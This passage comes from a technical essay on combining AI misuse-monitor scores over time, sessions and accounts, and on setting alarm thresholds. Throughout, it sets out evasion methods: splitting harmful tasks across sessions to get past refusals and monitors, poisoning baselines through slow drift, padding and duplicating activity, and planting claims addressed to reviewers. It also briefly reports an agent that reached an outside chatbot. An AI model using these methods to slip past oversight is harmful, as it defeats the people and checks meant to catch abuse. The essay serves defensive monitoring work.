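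This rough comparison of the maximum and the sum assumes 100 independent streams with k = 0.25, a lasting rise of 0.5 and one false alarm per 1,000 steps for the whole system. If one stream changes, the maximum takes about 67 steps to detect it and the sum takes more than 100, because random movement in the other 99 streams hides the rise. If all 100 change together, the sum takes about 2 steps and the maximum about 20.

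Adding the streams' log-likelihood ratios before forming a single CUSUM lets harmless streams cancel the evidence from affected ones. In this example, each harmless stream contributes −0.125 per step on average and each affected one +0.125. With one affected stream, the total falls by an average of 12.25 per step, so the CUSUM stays near zero. The total tends to rise only when more than half of the streams are affected. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, identify this cancellation as a cause of long delays.

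Their own rule is a compromise. The designer guesses the fraction p₀ of streams that an event will affect, and each stream contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ e^ℓ)

where ℓ is the stream's log-likelihood ratio for a change, with negative values set to zero. If p₀ is 0.1, a stream with ℓ = 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with ℓ = 10 contributes 7.7. Ten weak signals of 1 therefore add up to 1.6, although a plain sum would treat them as equal to the single strong one. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations, the rule was competitive with the alternatives and fairly robust to a wrong guess of p₀.

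Liu and colleagues get a similar effect with less computation. They discard local CUSUMs below a cut-off, subtract a constant from each one, or keep only the r largest, and then add up what remains. Summing separate CUSUMs also allows the changes to start at different times, which suits attacks that reach different monitors or accounts on different days. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends Xie and Siegmund's rule to streams that worsen gradually instead of jumping to a new level.

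This theory assumes independent streams, so it does not apply directly to the fast, session and historical scores of one account, whose nested windows share data. It fits separate accounts better, although a product update or a public holiday can shift the scores of thousands of accounts at once, and the sum would detect that as readily as an attack.

### When an attack enters the baseline

All these rules compare activity to a baseline. If the baseline is updated with recent activity, an attack that continues long enough becomes part of what counts as normal.

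NIDES updated its long-term profiles every day. With a 30-day half-life and equal activity each day, if a user switches entirely to new behaviour, that behaviour makes up 2.3% of the profile after one day, 15% after a week and 50% after 30 days. Because the profile counts records, an attacker can speed this up by generating more of them. A day with ten times the usual number of records, all of the new kind, makes up 19% of the profile. Measures of activity volume might catch such a burst, but the same amount of activity spread over several weeks would look less unusual.

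Harmful actions in the baseline shift its average and widen its spread. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each harmful action scores 6. The table shows how unusual the next harmful action looks when earlier ones are part of the baseline. The robust z-score uses the median and the typical distance from it.

| Harmful share of baseline | Ordinary z-score | Robust z-score |
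|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the ordinary z-score misses the attack once attack activity makes up a tenth of the baseline. The robust z-score detects it until that share reaches almost a third. Robust statistics therefore protect well against a few bad days in the baseline, but not against an attacker who has been active for most of the account's life.

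A patient attacker can also move the baseline in small steps without triggering an alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies this attack on a detector that represents normal traffic by a central point and flags anything beyond a set distance from it. The attacker can only add new data, and places each item just inside the limit to pull the centre towards the intended attack. If the detector learns from a fixed number of recent items, the number of items the attacker needs grows only in proportion to how far the centre must move, unless the operator imposes further constraints. The paper tests this analysis on real web traffic and attacks.

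A simplified version shows why forgetting old data helps the attacker. Suppose the intended attack lies three times as far from the centre as the alarm limit, so the attacker has to move the centre by twice the limit. If each new item has a weight of 1/1,000 and the weights of older items decay, this takes 2,000 items. If the detector instead starts with 1,000 items and weights all past data equally, it takes about 6,400, because each new item moves the centre less than the one before. For an attack six times as far from the centre as the limit, the figures are 5,000 and about 147,000. But a detector that weights all past data equally also adapts very slowly when a customer's work changes.

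Limiting the attacker's share of the data is a stronger defence. If the attacker supplies 10% of the items and harmless users supply the rest, the harmless items keep pulling the centre back, and on average the centre moves by at most 11% of the alarm limit. This protects a baseline built from many customers but not an account's own baseline, because an attacker who controls the account supplies all of its new data. This is another reason to compare each account with other accounts as well as with its own past.

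Delaying updates to the baseline makes slow drift easier to detect. With daily updates and a 30-day half-life, the data in the baseline are about 44 days old on average. If an attacker raises an account's daily score by 0.05 standard deviations a day, the gap between the current score and the baseline mean settles at 44 × 0.05, or 2.2 standard deviations. An alarm set at 3 would usually miss this drift. If data are added to the baseline after 30 days, their average age becomes 74 days and the gap settles at 3.7, which triggers the alarm. An attacker who knows about the delay can still avoid the alarm by raising the score by only 0.04 a day.

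Only a baseline that stops learning puts a fixed limit on the total drift. SRI International let NIDES administrators switch off profile updates for everyone or for chosen users. Anderson and colleagues switched them off while measuring false positives, to keep any anomalous records from altering the profiles. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) uses a baseline from before the drift began to compare detectors under gradual drift. Its detectors track the average prediction error, the variance of the error, or whether the error exceeds a high percentile. Unlike a researcher who creates the drift, an operator doesn't know when it starts and so can't be sure that the frozen baseline comes from a clean period.

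Freezing the baseline also makes legitimate changes look suspicious indefinitely. The accountant who moved to engineering in March would still trigger alarms in December. An operator can keep a frozen baseline beside an adaptive one and have someone check when the two disagree for several weeks. If the reviewer finds the new work legitimate, the operator can reset the frozen baseline.

Leaving flagged activity out of the adaptive baseline is a sensible precaution, but it slowly increases false alarms. Most flagged activity is harmless, so excluding all of it removes the upper end of normal behaviour and shrinks the estimated spread with each update. Returning cases to the baseline after a reviewer clears them avoids this, provided that reviewers have the time.

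## Detecting activity spread across sessions and accounts

Cumulative sums and long windows can find a slow campaign only if it raises the scores at least slightly. An attacker who splits a task finely enough may not raise them at all. Brown and colleagues cite a real espionage campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers gave an AI coding agent small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions.

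### What session scores leave out

Suppose two accounts have five sessions each, and a good monitor gives every session a score of 0.05. One account's sessions are unrelated. The outputs of the other's sessions combine into a working phishing kit, a set of tools for stealing passwords. Because the two lists of scores are identical, any aggregation rule, including a learned one, gives both accounts the same result. The difference is in the session text, so an operator who kept only the scores cannot detect it.

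Likelihood ratios have the same limit. If a session from a split attack is exactly as likely to score 0.05 as a harmless session is, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so adding the logarithms for any number of such sessions still gives 0. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, makes a similar argument about computer logs using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no calculation on a record can recover information the record has lost.

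If the scores do rise a little, averaging over more sessions helps, but often not soon enough. The table shows how many sessions must be averaged to reach 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Rise per harmful session (standard deviations) | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 40 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 |

An attack that takes only eight sessions would have to raise each session's score by about 1.1 standard deviations to be detected. If the increase is smaller, the operator needs something other than session scores, such as the text itself or a record of what each session produced.

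Splitting a task can also get it past the refusals of the model doing the work. *Magnet* describes 1,080 attempts to achieve two harmful aims across nine models. The success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the task was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The pattern did not hold for every model, and splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

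### Slow scans and hidden insiders

Network defenders have faced slow, scattered attacks for decades. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find machines that accept connections. An early detector flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a set period, so an attacker who knew the period could avoid detection by scanning more slowly.

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) replaced the time limit with a running likelihood ratio for each outside machine. Scanners have to guess addresses, so most of their connections fail, while ordinary users mostly contact machines that exist. The team assumed that 80% of a harmless machine's connections succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each success divides it by 4.

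The detector flags a machine when its ratio reaches 99 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99. These limits come from the team's targets of 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, since 0.99/0.01 is 99. Three failed attempts on different addresses give a ratio of 64 and a fourth gives 256, so four are enough to flag a machine, whether they take a second or most of a day.

On one day's traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the detector flagged all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing system had found. It needed four connection attempts on average, while the existing system waited for 20 addresses. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless machines (1.2%), 29 of which were web crawlers and proxies. That rate is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had separated harmless machines from suspected scanners by their share of failed connections, which the detector also measures.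 They call this approach nearly circular.

In the test, the detector stopped monitoring a machine once it had cleared it. A machine could therefore make four successful connections and then scan without being detected. A cumulative sum would avoid this problem because it never permanently clears a machine. Jung and colleagues also did not try to detect scans spread over many sources. If each source contacts only three addresses, no source's ratio can exceed 64, however many sources take part.

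*Knowing Who to Watch* (Chivers, Clark and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar idea to insiders whose actions are hidden among user errors and false alarms. For each person or machine, the system stores only the probability that it is working for an attacker. After each minor security event, the system updates the probabilities of everyone who might have caused it and then discards the event. A high probability is a reason to investigate more closely.

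In a simplified example, one of 100 machines is compromised, and the operator can trace each alert only to a group of five. One alert in ten comes from the attack, and the rest are random noise. A machine that appears in one group has a 2.9% chance of being the compromised one. If it also appears in the next group, and the other four machines are new, the chance rises to 8%. After five such groups, it is 71%. The software has to store only 100 probabilities, one for each machine, however many alerts arrive.

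Other designs keep the events themselves. Jung and colleagues describe SPICE, a system by Staniford and colleagues for finding very slow scans that may come from several addresses. SPICE gives each network packet an anomaly score, collects packets for days or weeks, and then searches for groups that belong together. It can therefore connect sources that would go undetected if each were judged only by its own ratio. SPICE needs much more computation and storage, whereas Chivers and colleagues designed their system to avoid storing large volumes of events.

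A running score works well when each event is weak evidence by itself, such as a failed connection, but not when an event is suspicious only in combination with another. For example, a request for a login page in March is unremarkable until the same account asks for a misleading email in April. If the system gave the March session a low score and deleted the text, it can't revise that score.

### Recording what each account has obtained

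*Magnet* proposes keeping a list of the capabilities that each account has obtained. Experts first divide each kind of attack into the capabilities it needs. For phishing, these might include a form that collects passwords and an email template. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each capability as present (1) or absent (0). The system combines the sessions with a bitwise OR, so a capability counts as present if any session produced it.

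If an attack needs five capabilities, each session can be recorded as five bits that mark which capabilities it produced. When an account's three sessions give 10000, 00100 and 10010, joining them with a bitwise OR gives 10110. The account has three of the five capabilities, so the system flags it if the operator's threshold is half. The first capability appears in two sessions but counts only once. Applying OR to session alarms would flag the account only if at least one session had raised an alarm, whereas this method can flag it even if no single session looks harmful.

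The paper compares this method with two others on 336 account histories. One judges each session separately. The other selects the 20 messages that most resemble the listed capabilities and gives them to a language model for a single verdict. All three methods use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Method | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 3 |
| Summary of the top 20 messages | 72.0% | 7 |
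| Capability record | 75.0% | 6 |

The false positive counts are calculated from the reported precision and F1 scores, assuming that half of the histories were harmful. On the same assumption, the capability record caught 126 attacks and the summary caught 121. This difference of five attacks is weak evidence that the record is better. The evidence for looking across sessions is much stronger, because both methods caught at least 46 more attacks than judging sessions separately.

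The introduction to *Magnet* attributes the summary's weakness partly to dilution by harmless sessions, but the paper's own test doesn't support this. Adding harmless sessions to the attack histories had little effect on the accuracy of any method. A selection of the 20 most relevant messages should be fairly resistant to such padding, for the same reason that an average of a fixed number of top scores is.

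Repeated messages did more damage. When the researchers copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times, the summary's recall fell from 59% to 43%. Recall dropped sharply between 15 copies (71%) and 20 copies (44%). This fits a summary with 20 places, because 20 copies of one high-ranking message can fill it. Removing duplicates before choosing the top 20 would be a simple defence, at least against exact copies.

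The capability record's recall varied between 62% and 73%, with no steady trend after the first few steps. Copies can't change the result of an OR, so part of that variation probably comes from the language model marking the same material differently. The test had only 100 attacks, so differences of a few points between the methods are not meaningful.

With an OR, a capability never leaves the account's record, so harmless customers can slowly collect the components of an attack by chance. Short tests may not reveal this weakness. If each harmless session had a 1% chance of producing each of five listed capabilities, independently, and the system flagged accounts with at least three, it would flag about 0.8% of harmless accounts after 10 sessions but 74% after 100. Noisy-OR has the same problem with long sessions.

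The operator could drop capabilities from the count after some months, though a patient attacker could wait until they are dropped. It could also use the count to decide when a reviewer should check whether the components fit together. A web developer's login form and email template, for example, may well belong to two unrelated projects. The reviewer can check this only if the operator has kept the sessions, or at least the relevant outputs.

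Keeping the text also lets the operator change the list. If an expert adds a sixth capability in June, the operator needs the text to check whether an account obtained it in May, because the old zeros and ones don't record it. Being able to add capabilities matters because the method can only detect attacks that an expert has already divided into components. The test attacks had two aims, phishing and making an incendiary weapon, and the researchers knew the components of both in advance. Recall on unfamiliar attacks could be much lower.

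### Giving a model the whole history

A more flexible approach is to let a language model read an account's history and look for connections that nobody listed in advance. Azarafrooz tested this with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026. It contains 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless histories, half of which resemble attacks. One set keeps the attacks' original wording. In a harder set, another model reworded the sessions that had looked suspicious to try to get each one past a judge that reads sessions separately.

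The test compared three ways of using the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge read each session separately, the full log of all the sessions, or a selection from a memory limited to 50 entries.

| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
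| Bounded memory | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The judge detected the fewest attacks when it read the full log, even though the log contains everything it sees in the other two conditions. The longest log filled only 15% of its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so the judge did not run out of room. Among the reworded attacks, the full-log reading caught five that the separate readings missed, but missed six that they caught. In those six, at least one session still looked suspicious by itself, and Azarafrooz thinks the many ordinary-looking sessions around it diluted the evidence.

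AI control research studies how to use AI agents that may work against their operators. In this field, Pramod and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work, in which tracking the build-up of suspicion helped more than showing a monitor more history.

The bounded memory filters messages before the judge reads them. For each kind of agent, such as a customer-support assistant, the software creates examples of acceptable requests and converts them to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then measures how far each new message is from those examples:

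w = max(0, s − τ)

Here s is the distance score, and τ is a cut-off that 90% of the acceptable examples fall below. Messages with weight w = 0 never enter the memory. The judge reads the original text of the rest in order of weight. If the memory is full, the software merges two entries, favouring pairs that are close in meaning. It adds their weights and shows the judge the text of the heavier one.

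The limit of 50 entries probably had no effect, because the longest attack history had 40 messages and the memory should never have filled up. If so, the advantage over the full log must come from something else, such as the filter, the order of the messages or the judge's instructions, which also differed. The result supports removing ordinary messages before a model looks for connections, but provides little evidence about how well the memory would work once full.

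The benchmark is also small. On the reworded attacks, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 54% to 86% for the memory and 32% to 68% for the full log. Comparing the two methods attack by attack gives slightly clearer evidence of a difference. The memory caught seven attacks that the full log missed, and missed one that the full log caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

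All the judges and the model that reworded the attacks were Claude models, the histories were synthetic, and nobody had tuned the instructions. Azarafrooz therefore advises treating every figure as an indication of an effect's direction, not a precise estimate. An operator who raised an alarm whenever any of the three methods did would catch 21 of the 26 reworded attacks, but would also flag at least 12 of the 28 harmless histories.

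A model that reads many sessions together can be misled by what it reads, because the attacker wrote part of the text and may have addressed some of it to the reviewer. For example, a late session might claim that all the earlier activity was an authorised drill. If a detector drops the case because of this claim, the benchmark counts the attack as missed. As with the security-test contract discussed earlier, the operator has to verify such a claim before the case can be dropped.

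### Linking separate accounts

A record kept for one account can't detect an attack spread across many. *Magnet* suggests linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, which are harder to change than a user name. These links can group different users together or miss accounts that belong to the same user. Jung and colleagues point out that on networks, many machines may share one address, and one machine may use several over time. A capability record for a university's shared address would combine the work of thousands of students.

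Brown and colleagues instead link requests by their content. They reasoned that the parts of a split attack have subtle features in common because they serve the same goal. Their monitor, published in May 2026, works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request.
2. The software converts the request to an embedding and places it in the most similar group of earlier requests, from any account. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
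3. Each group keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates, in order of score. The software checks whether the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and whether each of them exceeds a minimum.
4. If both conditions hold, or if the new request has a high score of its own, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

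With k = 3, a minimum of 0.3 and a threshold of 1.2, scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40 would lead to a review because they add up to 1.25. Scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20 would not, even though they add up to 1.30, because two of them are below the minimum. The minimum prevents one high score from making a group look like a coordinated attack. Like other top-k rules with a fixed k, this one resists padding.

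The scores determine only when the language model runs. Its decision depends on the text, so the system can catch attacks whose individual scores are unremarkable. The model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. Grouping also reduces computation, because the software compares a new request with the centre of each group instead of with every earlier transcript. About 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor alone.

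The team hid its attacks in simulated traffic from coding agents and web chats. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and the false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with a refusal. Both the standard monitor and the new one used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Recall, standard monitor | Recall, cross-account monitor |
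|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% at 2.72% false positives | 81.1% to 87.2% at 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | 55% at 1.47% | 65.8% at 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, a looser setting of the cross-account monitor reached 85.0% recall at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor's false-positive rate was 9.01% at the same recall. The cross-account monitor also detected attacks earlier. In the slowest cases, about 25 harmful steps occurred before detection, compared with 37 for the standard monitor, though a hacking attempt can do a lot of damage in 25 steps.

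Even the strictest of these settings would cause refusals in many harmless conversations on a large service. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the standard monitor narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The figures in the table don't show how much, because the false-positive rates differ between the rows. But a rule that adds up the highest scores should lose some of its advantage as harmless traffic grows. If 1% of harmless requests exceed the minimum, at least three will do so in 1.4% of groups of 50 harmless requests and in 88% of groups of 500. The operator then has to either raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or send many more groups to the language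 model.

Smaller groups would reduce such coincidences, but an attack could more easily be split across several of them. The team saw this problem when six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Rewording could scatter related requests over neighbouring groups and delay the review, so the final version collects evidence from several nearby groups. Earlier versions also kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The team reduced the false alarms by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious requests.

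People trying to write jailbreaks tended to reuse variants of the same prompt under new user names, which unexpectedly helped the monitor because it could compare those variants. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then stopped rising.

Similar requests from many accounts can be harmless, as when a class of students works on the same security exercise, and the simulated traffic may have contained few such cases. The test policy also forbade hacking-competition exercises, so a service that allows them would need to change the language model's instructions and measure false positives again. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise each part of a task can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

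## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the rule

The cross-account tests had at least one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. On a large service, harmful conversations may be a thousand times rarer, in which case even a very good rule will produce mostly false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth when harm is rare

If a service has a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, a combined rule with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will catch 8 harmful sessions and flag about 1,000 harmless ones each day. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all of the roughly 1,008 alarms takes 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people.

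Raising recall barely changes this. With perfect recall, reviewers would get 10 true alarms among 1,010. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would give them 8 true alarms among 108.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms well before that point. The evidence for this came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

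The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it looks. In the million-session example, 99.9998% of the sessions without an alarm are harmless, but a monitor that missed every harmful session would have almost the same figure, because 99.999% of all sessions are harmless.

Operators can have a language model screen the rule's alarms before reviewers see them. If the model forwards 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get 57 alarms, of which about 7 are true. Operators have to measure the 5% rate on harmless sessions that the rule has already flagged, because these are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary sessions.

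Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the example, one alarm raises the chance of harm from 0.001% to 0.8%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to about 86%. But a customer who tests security systems for a living will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, so the second alarm is often not independent. Waiting also gives fast attacks time to finish.

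### Choosing the threshold

The operator should first decide how many alarms people can review properly. If they can review 200 a day and the system handles a million sessions a day, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.02%. Lowering the false-positive rate also lowers recall. If the combined scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a rule with 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has about 65% recall at 0.02%.

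The operator then runs the whole rule on fresh harmless traffic and finds the threshold that gives this rate. Adding up the monitors' separate rates isn't enough, because their false alarms may overlap. In a sample of about 500,000 sessions, about 100 would score above the threshold, enough to keep the typical error in the rate near a tenth of the target. The operator can use unlabelled live traffic, since at most 10 of the day's 200 or so alarms could be real.

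A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target false-positive rate by a lot. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on 58 harmless transcripts, aiming for a rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on 525 others. Across 12 combinations of monitor and language model, it ranged from 1.3% to 13%. The monitor with the 1.3% rate caught only 54% of attacks, but would have caught 86% with a threshold chosen on the larger set.

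Some monitors have no threshold that fits the budget. One prompted monitor in the same benchmark gave its top score to 31% of harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything flagged at least that many. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of attacks. With a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold for the benchmark's main model. An operator with a limit of 0.02% would have a much harder time finding one.

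Averaging more samples or adding a second monitor's score can break such ties. Reviewing a random selection of the tied cases also stays within the budget, but it loses most of the monitor's recall. If 0.5% of harmless sessions share the top score and reviewers can take only 0.02%, they see one tied session in 25 and therefore at most 4% of the attacks.

The operator then divides the allowance among the windows. Alarms per day work better here than alarm rates, because a fast monitor scores actions while a historical monitor scores accounts. For example, the fast window might get 80 alarms, the session window 60 and the historical window 60. If 30 cases each trigger alarms in two windows, reviewers get 170 different cases, and the operator can lower the thresholds until reviewers get 200. To improve the split, the operator can move 20 alarms from one window to another and count how many planted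 attacks (artificial harmful cases inserted to test the system) are newly caught and how many are newly missed. The best split depends on which attacks the operator planted, so every window should keep a minimum share.

The operator should compare aggregation rules only after this, and always at the same number of false alarms. AUC can be misleading, as it was for the maximum in the particle-physics tests. When Pramod and colleagues gave monitors only the agent's current message, Mistral Small 3.2 had an AUC of 0.877 and the much smaller Qwen3.5 2B had 0.863. But with false positives limited to 10%, Mistral caught 35% of decomposition attacks and Qwen caught 69%.

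The operator should test both rules on the same planted attacks. If one catches 140 of 200 and the other catches 130, the gap of 10 could come from 18 attacks that only the first caught and 8 that only the second caught. Two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the operator should plant more attacks before choosing.

### Tests that expose masking

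A rule can pass this comparison and still fail when a monitor breaks or an attacker pads a session. The following tests change one thing at a time.

| Test | Healthy result | Rules that tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each monitor in turn | Recall falls slightly or stays level | Mean: recall may rise. Learned weights: recall may collapse |
| Hold one monitor high | Harmful cases still rank above harmless ones | Maximum |
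| Pad a harmful case with harmless activity | The score stays above the threshold | Mean |
| Duplicate activity | The score barely changes | Noisy-OR and summed log-likelihood ratios |
| Spread an attack over more windows | A longer window catches what each session misses | Maximum of session scores |
| Vary the length | The false-positive rate is similar at every length | Maximum and noisy-OR: it rises. Mean: it falls |

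To test each monitor's contribution, the operator removes one monitor at a time and resets the threshold to keep the same false-positive rate. If recall rises, the removed monitor was masking the others. For example, suppose the rule averages the scores of three independent monitors, and an attack raises only one score, by 3 standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the rule misses this attack 72% of the time. Removing one of the two unaffected monitors reduces this to 58%. The same monitor may be the only one that detects another kind of attack, so the operator should check recall on each kind separately before dropping it. A second version of the test keeps the formula unchanged and simulates a monitor outage to check whether the software treats a missing score as zero.

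The operator fixes one monitor at 0.95 for every case, harmful or harmless, and checks whether the planted attacks are still among the 200 highest scores. If the rule takes the maximum, nearly every case ties at 0.95. Suppose the other two monitors report 0.10 and 0.10 for a harmless case and 0.90 and 0.10 for a harmful one. Noisy-OR gives 0.960 and 0.996, which ranks the harmful case higher, but both scores would pass almost any threshold, and reviewers would get far more cases than they could handle. The mean also keeps the order, and it rises by the same amount for every case, so the operator can correct it by moving the threshold.

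To test the rule against padding, the operator keeps the threshold fixed, as it would be in live use, and adds growing amounts of real harmless activity before, between and after the harmful steps, until the session is as long as the longest on the service. Real activity works better than blank or repeated filler because harmless activity rarely scores zero. In Pramod and colleagues' padded transcripts, recall fell for every monitor with a usable threshold, but only by 1 to 5 points. The padding was mild, so these results don't show what a hundred times as much would do to recall.

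The **duplication** test needs harmless cases to check that copying doesn't inflate the score. With noisy-OR, ten copies of a harmless action that scores 0.3 get a combined score of 0.97. The test also needs harmful cases to check that copying doesn't lower the score, which happened with the top-20 summary of account histories.

The operator tests **spreading** by dividing the steps of one planted attack among two, five and ten sessions, then among several accounts. For example, suppose an attack has ten steps that each score 1 standard deviation above normal. If all ten are in one ten-step session, an alarm on the session's mean score, set to a 1% false-positive rate, catches the attack 80% of the time. If the attacker puts two of the steps in each of five sessions, alongside eight harmless steps, the chance that any session raises an alarm falls to 21%. Without the attack, that chance would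 still be about 5%. Some of the divided attacks should also cross the boundary between two time windows.

**Varying length.** An acceptable overall false-positive rate can hide a very high rate for long sessions. If 1% of harmless sessions are very long and the rule flags 2% of those, they use up the whole 0.02% allowance, and the operator would have to stop flagging short sessions entirely to stay within it. Measuring the rate separately for harmless sessions of different lengths exposes this problem, which was severe for some of the token probes described earlier.

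### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm counts toward recall even if it comes after the attacker has finished. Pramod and colleagues designed their October 2026 benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to measure timing too. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the harm window, the period described earlier between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the attacker's goal.

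In one transcript, a user leads an agent through a phishing attack. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. So the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 1 is too early to count, and one at message 71 is too late.

The table gives results on decomposition attacks for four monitors built on Gemma 4. Each recall and timing figure is the best achieved by any threshold that kept false positives to at most 10%.

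| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model extracted | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. The figures are also optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds set beforehand, the monitor that judged actions in context placed only 21% of its first flags in the window. On prompt injections, where the agent usually turns harmful at one clear point, it placed about 94% correctly even with a threshold set beforehand.

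Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks were early. Of the 21 examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or looking up a private person. Two were on steps already harmful, which suggests that the labeled window opened slightly late, and one had no harmful content before it. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the scores by 14 to 27 points. The whole-conversation monitor scored poorly partly because it flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it.

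I think the low scores therefore matter most to an operator who blocks sessions automatically. Stopping an agent because it drafted a strange email will disrupt some legitimate work, while sending the email to a reviewer may be what the operator wants. The benchmark's refusals are a similar case. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models, always before the refusal. An operator who wants to find malicious users may welcome those flags, but they are false alarms for one who wants to stop harmful actions.

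The aggregation rule also affects when the alarm is raised. Suppose an agent's action scores jump from 0 to 1 when it obeys an injected instruction. A ten-action mean with a threshold of 0.5 raises the alarm at the fifth harmful action. Its recall on long attacks would be perfect, but it would miss any attack that finished in two actions. Noisy-OR can raise the alarm too early, because small scores can push it over the threshold long before anything harmful happens.

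Raising the threshold can improve timing even though it never improves recall. If four successive actions score 4, 6, 7 and 9 and the third is the first harmful one, a threshold of 6 flags too early and a threshold of 7 flags on time. The operator therefore has to measure timing at the threshold the system will use.

A timely alarm also doesn't guarantee a timely response. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, so a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the behaviour three minutes after the flag, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

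### From planted attack to human decision

When harm is this rare, operators have to plant attacks to measure recall, because reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would turn up too few misses. In the million-session example, the rule misses two harmful sessions a day, so reviewers who checked 1,000 unflagged sessions every day would find a missed one about every 500 days.

GovAI recommends following those attacks through the whole monitoring process. It asks companies that monitor their internal AI agents to report four things:

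- the share of model outputs that the monitors cover, for each type of deployment
- the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

It also advises them to make planted attacks similar to the real attacks they might face, because otherwise they would learn little about real attacks from the results.

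The second figure can be much lower than the monitor's recall, because a later filter may discard what the monitor flagged. If the rule flags 80 of 100 planted attacks, the language model that screens alarms passes on 90% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they receive, 54 attacks lead to action. If the monitors cover 90% of activity, the expected number falls to about 49.

According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of these reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only the obvious cases, this result is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

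Planting attacks can also make reviewers look better than they are. If 20 planted attacks reach them each day along with 8 real ones, true alarms become more than three times as common, and reviewers may pay more attention than usual. Planting only a few at a time reduces this effect but lengthens the test.

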